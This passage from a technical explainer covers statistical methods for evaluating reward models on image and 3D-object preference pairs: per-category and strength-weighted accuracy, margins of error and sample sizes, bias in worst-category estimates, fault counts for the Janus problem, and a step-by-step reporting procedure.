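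The team also measured each reward model's accuracy in six categories of human-labelled pairs, including coding, mathematics and hard prompts. They rescaled these accuracies so that every category had the same mean and spread across models. They then summarised each model by a single quantile of its category results, trying quantiles from the lowest to the highest. Low quantiles predicted the Arena scores better than high ones, with a peak correlation of 0.80.

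With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.80 has a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 0.96. The team also selected the peak correlation after trying many quantiles, and some prompts belonged to more than one category. The paper reports a correlation of 0.77 for its evaluations overall, so the advantage of looking at weak categories could easily be due to chance.

The pattern doesn't appear in the paper's second test set, which covers five subjects with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. The correlation with Arena scores, calculated from the published tables, is about 0.66 for the mean accuracy over the five subjects and about 0.29 for the lowest rescaled subject accuracy. One reward model, InternLM2-7B-Reward, ranked only 44% of code pairs correctly, yet the language model trained with it scored 26 points higher on the Arena than the model it started from. Low accuracy in a category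 therefore does harm only if training and later use depend on that category.

The rescaling also points to a problem with taking the minimum of raw accuracies, which often identifies the hardest category instead of a particular model's weakness. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, was the lowest-scoring subject for five of the nine reward models, mainly because it is hard for all of them. Where people have labelled each pair several times, an evaluator can subtract the model's accuracy in each category from the human ceiling for that category and report the largest gap.

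Frick and colleagues also measured how closely each reward model's ranking of 20 language models matched the human ranking. This agreement had almost no correlation with the results of training, whereas pairwise accuracy was the best single predictor. *RewardBench 2* applies a similar check to text on a larger scale, correlating accuracy in each of its domains with performance on several downstream tasks across 113 reward models. With the same correlations for images, a developer could give more weight to the categories that predict performance in the intended use.

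### Weighting pairs by the strength of the preference

None of the measures so far distinguishes a narrow preference from an obvious one. Strength-weighted accuracy gives each pair i a weight s_i:

A_s = Σ s_i · 1[pair i correct] / Σ s_i.

Weighted accuracy measures how much of the human preference in the test set the model gets right. If annotators rated both outputs, the weight s_i of pair i can be the difference between the average ratings. If they only voted, it can be |2p_i − 1|, where p_i is the share who chose the winner. A 9–1 vote then has a weight of 0.8 and a 6–4 vote a weight of 0.2.

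Suppose a test set has 60 pairs with 9–1 votes and 40 with 6–4 votes. One model ranks 54 of the clear pairs and 22 of the close ones correctly, and another ranks 48 and 28 correctly. Both have a plain accuracy of 76%, but their strength-weighted accuracies are 85.0% and 78.6% because the second model makes twice as many errors on the clear pairs, which count more.

When strength is a difference in ratings, multiplying 1 − A_s by the average rating difference gives the average rating lost per choice through the judge's errors. Unlike plain accuracy, this takes the size of the errors into account.

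Vote shares are a rough substitute for ratings. A vote can be unanimous when ten people each slightly prefer a brighter image, and evenly split when people have strong but opposing preferences. Many datasets have only one vote per pair, so every pair gets the same weight and A_s equals plain accuracy.

For 3D objects, weighting pairs by annotator agreement can also hide the fault an evaluator is looking for. If half the annotators miss a second face because it appears only briefly as the object turns, the vote will be close and the pair will get little weight. Calculating A_s within each category, alongside plain accuracy, keeps such pairs visible.

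Imai and colleagues address preference strength in training, but their method, MixDPO, doesn't supply weights for a test. Standard preference training uses one fixed value for how sharply people distinguish between answers. MixDPO replaces that value with a distribution learned from people's choices. The distribution describes how much preference strength varies across a dataset, but it doesn't identify which pairs people felt strongly about. The robot evaluations suit A_s better because their human scores already show how far apart the two videos are.

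### Margins of error and sample sizes

Small categories have large margins of error. For an accuracy a on n independent pairs, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 · √( a(1 − a)/n ).

In the 1,000-pair example, this gives margins of ±2.2 percentage points for the pooled accuracy, ±9.8 for the back views and ±13.9 for the top views. The back views have the lowest accuracy, 45% against 50% for the top views, but the margins are too wide to tell which of the two is really worse.

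For averages with chosen weights, the margin is 1.96 · √( Σ w_c² a_c(1 − a_c)/n_c ). It is ±4.4 points for the macro average and ±4.9 for the studio's reweighted accuracy, both about twice the margin of the pooled figure. These margins are wider because the two averages give more weight to categories with few pairs.

Turning the first formula around gives the number of pairs needed for a margin m:

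n = 1.96² · a(1 − a)/m².

When accuracy in a category is near 50%, estimating it to within ±5 points takes about 385 pairs, and ±10 points takes 97. At 90% accuracy, 139 pairs are enough for ±5 points. A test with 20 categories and 385 pairs in each would need 7,700 pairs, which is practical for altered images but expensive if several people must label each pair.

The formula breaks down for very small categories. If a model ranks ten out of ten pairs correctly, the margin is zero, as if its accuracy were certainly 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against such intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred examples, and finds that bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the test data, also perform poorly there. The paper recommends Bayesian intervals or frequentist methods designed for small samples. One of the latter, the Wilson interval, is

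( a + z²/2n ± z√( a(1 − a)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ), with z = 1.96.

The 95% Wilson interval for ten correct pairs out of ten runs from 72% to 100%. For the 50 top views, it runs from 36.6% to 63.4%, which is close to the normal-approximation interval because the sample is larger and accuracy is near 50%.

Both formulas assume that the pairs are independent. Suppose the 100 back-view pairs come from 20 prompts, with five pairs each, and results for the same prompt have a correlation of 0.2. The variance is then 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times as large, and the margin grows from ±9.8 to ±13.1. An evaluator can account for this by computing the interval from resampled whole prompts, though that interval is also unreliable when there are very few prompts.

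The margins also depend on what the evaluator wants to know. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from NIST, the US standards institute, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish accuracy on the items in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider universe of similar items. If a developer cares only about those 1,000 pairs, 86.0% is exact for a model with fixed scores. The ±2.2 points apply when the result is used to estimate accuracy on other pairs drawn in the same way. Their statistical models also estimate how difficult each item is, which helps show whether low accuracy in a category comes from hard items or a weak reward model.

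Many published evaluations give no margins of error. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes this as the status quo in AI evaluation, along with running statistics directly on a language model's judgements. Some test sets take their labels from such a judge, so the confidence interval for a reward model's accuracy describes agreement with the judge and can be narrow even if people would have chosen differently.

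### The lowest of many small categories

Chance also pushes the minimum down. Suppose a test has 20 categories of 50 pairs and the model's true accuracy is 80% in every one. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 5.7 points, so the expected lowest is about 69%, and the evaluator would report an 11-point weakness that doesn't exist. With the same 1,000 pairs in five categories of 200, the expected lowest would be about 77%. Worst-category accuracies from tests with different numbers or sizes of categories are therefore not comparable.

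The gap between the best and worst categories is biased in the same way. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) show that six common measures of differences between groups all exaggerate those differences. One of their simulations has 100 groups of 50 people, with a true accuracy of 80% in every group. The highest and lowest measured accuracies in such data would typically be about 28 percentage points apart.

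Lum and colleagues recommend the variance between groups, because its bias has a simple form. On average, the variance of the measured accuracies equals the true variance plus the average squared standard error. Subtracting the second part gives

V = (1/(K − 1)) Σ (a_c − ā)² − (1/K) Σ a_c(1 − a_c)/n_c,

where ā is the macro average. A negative result counts as zero.

In Multimodal RewardBench 2's results by prompt source, Gemini 3 Pro's five accuracies have a standard deviation of 3.4 points. Sampling error alone would produce about 3.5, so the formula gives a corrected variance of zero. For GPT-4.1, the correction lowers the standard deviation from 6.6 to 5.4 points. In the 1,000-pair example, it lowers the standard deviation only from 25.6 to 25.3 points.

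A bootstrap interval for V must also account for the noise that resampling adds. When Lum and colleagues used the ordinary bootstrap on groups with equal true accuracy, none of the 1,000 simulated 95% intervals contained the true variance of zero, even with the correction above. After they corrected for both sources of noise, 99.7% did. The choice of method also changed the conclusion on real census data. For a model predicting who earns more than $50,000, uncorrected intervals indicated that the rate of correctly identified high earners differed by race and by age, while the corrected intervals were consistent with no difference.

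To estimate the individual category accuracies, an evaluator can pull each one towards the average, with small categories moving furthest:

â_c = ā + (a_c − ā) · V/(V + σ_c²),

where σ_c² is the squared standard error of category c. GPT-4.1 scored 58.6% on the 111 WISE pairs, and its macro average was 66.6%. With V = 29 and σ_c² = 22, in squared percentage points, the estimate for WISE becomes about 62%. In the 1,000-pair example, V is so large that the top views move only from 50% to 51.4%.

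*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) compares several methods that share information between groups in this way. The three leading methods gave substantially more accurate estimates than treating each group separately. One is a regression that predicts a group's result from its attributes, so an estimate for animals seen from behind can use evidence from other animals and other back views. These methods are less suitable for detecting failures in small categories. If a model fails on all five pairs in a category, the estimate will move most of the way back to the average, and a reader who sees only the estimate will miss the failure.

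An evaluator who wants to report the lowest category accuracy can use half of the pairs to find the lowest category and the other half to measure its accuracy. The selection doesn't bias the second measurement, although it comes from half as many pairs. Another option is to widen all the intervals so that the stated confidence level applies to them jointly. With four categories, this raises the margin for the back views from ±9.8 to ±12.4 points, but their accuracy is still far below that of the front views.

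### Choosing the categories

Developers can raise a model's scores by changing the categories, even if its predictions stay the same. In the 1,000-pair example, the model makes 140 errors however the pairs are grouped. Splitting the front views into two groups with 95% accuracy each raises the macro average from 69.5% to 74.6%. Merging the side, back and top views into one category called "not front" raises the worst-category accuracy from 45% to 72.5%.

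Publishing the categories before testing any model prevents developers from choosing them to suit the results, but it doesn't guarantee that the categories are useful. Lum and colleagues point out that judging whether a set of groups is appropriate depends on how people will use the model. For 3D objects, known faults are a sensible starting point. Second faces, missing parts and broken surfaces could each have a category, as could the views from which people can see these faults.

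Some failures occur only in certain combinations of categories. Suppose a reward model ranks 95% of pairs correctly for animals seen from the front and furniture seen from behind, but only 65% for animals seen from behind and furniture seen from the front. If the four groups are equally large, accuracy is 80% for animals, for furniture, for front views and for back views, so the weakness doesn't show in any of these figures. It would show if accuracy were reported for every combination, but six subjects, four views and five kinds of fault make 120 combinations, with only about eight pairs each in a test set of 1,000.

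Automatic methods can search for categories with low accuracy that nobody listed in advance. One method trains a decision tree to predict, from tags such as subject, view and prompt length, which pairs the reward model misranks. Branches with many errors become candidate categories. Another method clusters the pairs by neural network features, though this had mixed results in the X-ray study. Researchers could also use a language model to find possible common features in descriptions of the misranked pairs.

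The results of all these searches need to be confirmed on new pairs, because a group can score low by chance. If 200 unrelated groups of 50 pairs all had a true accuracy of 80%, the lowest-scoring group would be expected to score about 63%. On new pairs from that group, accuracy would return to about 80%, whereas a real weakness would persist. A search also can't isolate 3D objects with a second face on the back if its tags and features come only from front views.

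### Counting faults directly

An evaluator can also count how many generated objects have a particular fault. This doesn't require comparing candidates, so the count includes prompts where every candidate is bad.

Fei, Parameshwara and colleagues (2024), in *A Quantitative Evaluation of Score Distillation Sampling Based Text-to-3D*, did this by hand for the Janus problem. They ran 12 text-to-3D methods on 100 prompts each and inspected every object, counting repeated faces and subtler errors, such as a corgi with three ears. People also judged whether each object matched its prompt well. The last column gives the FID, which measures how far the rendered views, as a collection, differ from images made by Stable Diffusion. Lower values are taken as more realistic.

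| Method | Objects with the Janus problem | Good match to the prompt | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamFusion | 69% | 63% | 116.6 |
| ProlificDreamer | 78% | 72% | 83.9 |
| GaussianDreamer | 46% | 74% | 93.3 |
| MVDream | 0% | 73% | 81.0 |
| DreamGaussian with MVDream | 8% | 51% | 158.9 |

ProlificDreamer and MVDream score almost equally on prompt matching and realism, yet one produced the fault in 78 objects and the other in none. A developer who looked only at those two measures would have no reason to suspect a difference.

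Fault counts also need margins of error. Finding no faults in 100 objects is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.6%. Adding Armandpour and colleagues' negative-prompt method to DreamFusion lowered the count from 69 to 64, but a difference this small could be due to chance in samples of this size. The prompts include equal numbers of objects and animals, and Fei and colleagues noticed the fault more often in animals, but they report only one rate for each method. DreamFusion's 69% could therefore mean 50% of objects and 88% of animals.

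Inspecting 1,200 objects by hand is slow, so the team tried to build an automatic detector. It films the object in a full circle and uses an image model, DINO-v2 or CLIP, to measure how different each frame is from the first, which shows the front. If dist_k is that difference for frame k of K, the detector calls the frame a repeat of the front when

dist_k < ρ · (dist_2 + dist_K),

where ρ is an adjustable constant. Frames 2 and K are the neighbours of the first, so they should resemble it. A run of similar frames in the middle of the video suggests a face on the back.

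The detector's best accuracy was around 50%, and Fei and colleagues consider it too unreliable to use. Across the 12 methods, 46% of the objects had the fault, so always answering "no fault" would have been right for the other 54%. The team suspects that the image models don't represent parts such as eyes and noses in enough detail. The method would also have trouble with a vase, which is supposed to look the same from behind. The team also tried captions, without success. Newer vision-language models may do better, but evaluators would have to check them against hand counts too.

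A fault count describes the generator, so it doesn't replace a test of the reward model. A combined test would compare the fault count among objects that the reward model picks with the count among objects picked at random from the same candidates. If 30% of the random objects have a second face and 45% of the chosen ones do, the reward model is favouring objects with that fault. Repeating the count during training would show whether the fault is becoming more common.

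### A reporting procedure

An evaluator could put these measures together as follows.

1. List the uses of the reward model and the faults that matter in each. Define the categories from this list, write a rule for pairs with several faults, and publish both before testing any model.
2. Set a margin of error for each category and work out how many pairs it requires. If a category is too rare in ordinary outputs, collect extra pairs for it or make altered ones, and report detection rates on altered pairs separately from accuracy on human-labelled ones.
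3. Ask at least two people to label each pair independently. Have them record the winner, how strongly they prefer it, which fault decided the choice and from which view they saw it. Keep "Tie" and "Both bad" as separate answers.
4. Calculate how often annotators agree in each category. This gives a human reference for the model's accuracy.
5. Fix the rules for ties, unreadable answers and presentation order, then run every reward model on the same pairs.
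6. Calculate the accuracy and interval for each category, resampling whole prompts if several pairs share one. Add the macro average and, if the expected use is known, the reweighted accuracy with its weights. Report strength-weighted accuracy if the labels include ratings or enough votes.
7. Find the lowest category on half the pairs and measure it on the other half. Treat any group found by an automatic search in the same way, and label it as found after the fact.
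8. Count the main faults in a sample of the generator's outputs, both among those the reward model chooses and among those picked at random.
9. Publish a table with the numbers of pairs, prompts, correct rankings, ties and errors in each category, next to the accuracy, its interval and the human reference. Release the score and category labels for every pair, so that developers with a different use in mind can apply their own weights.
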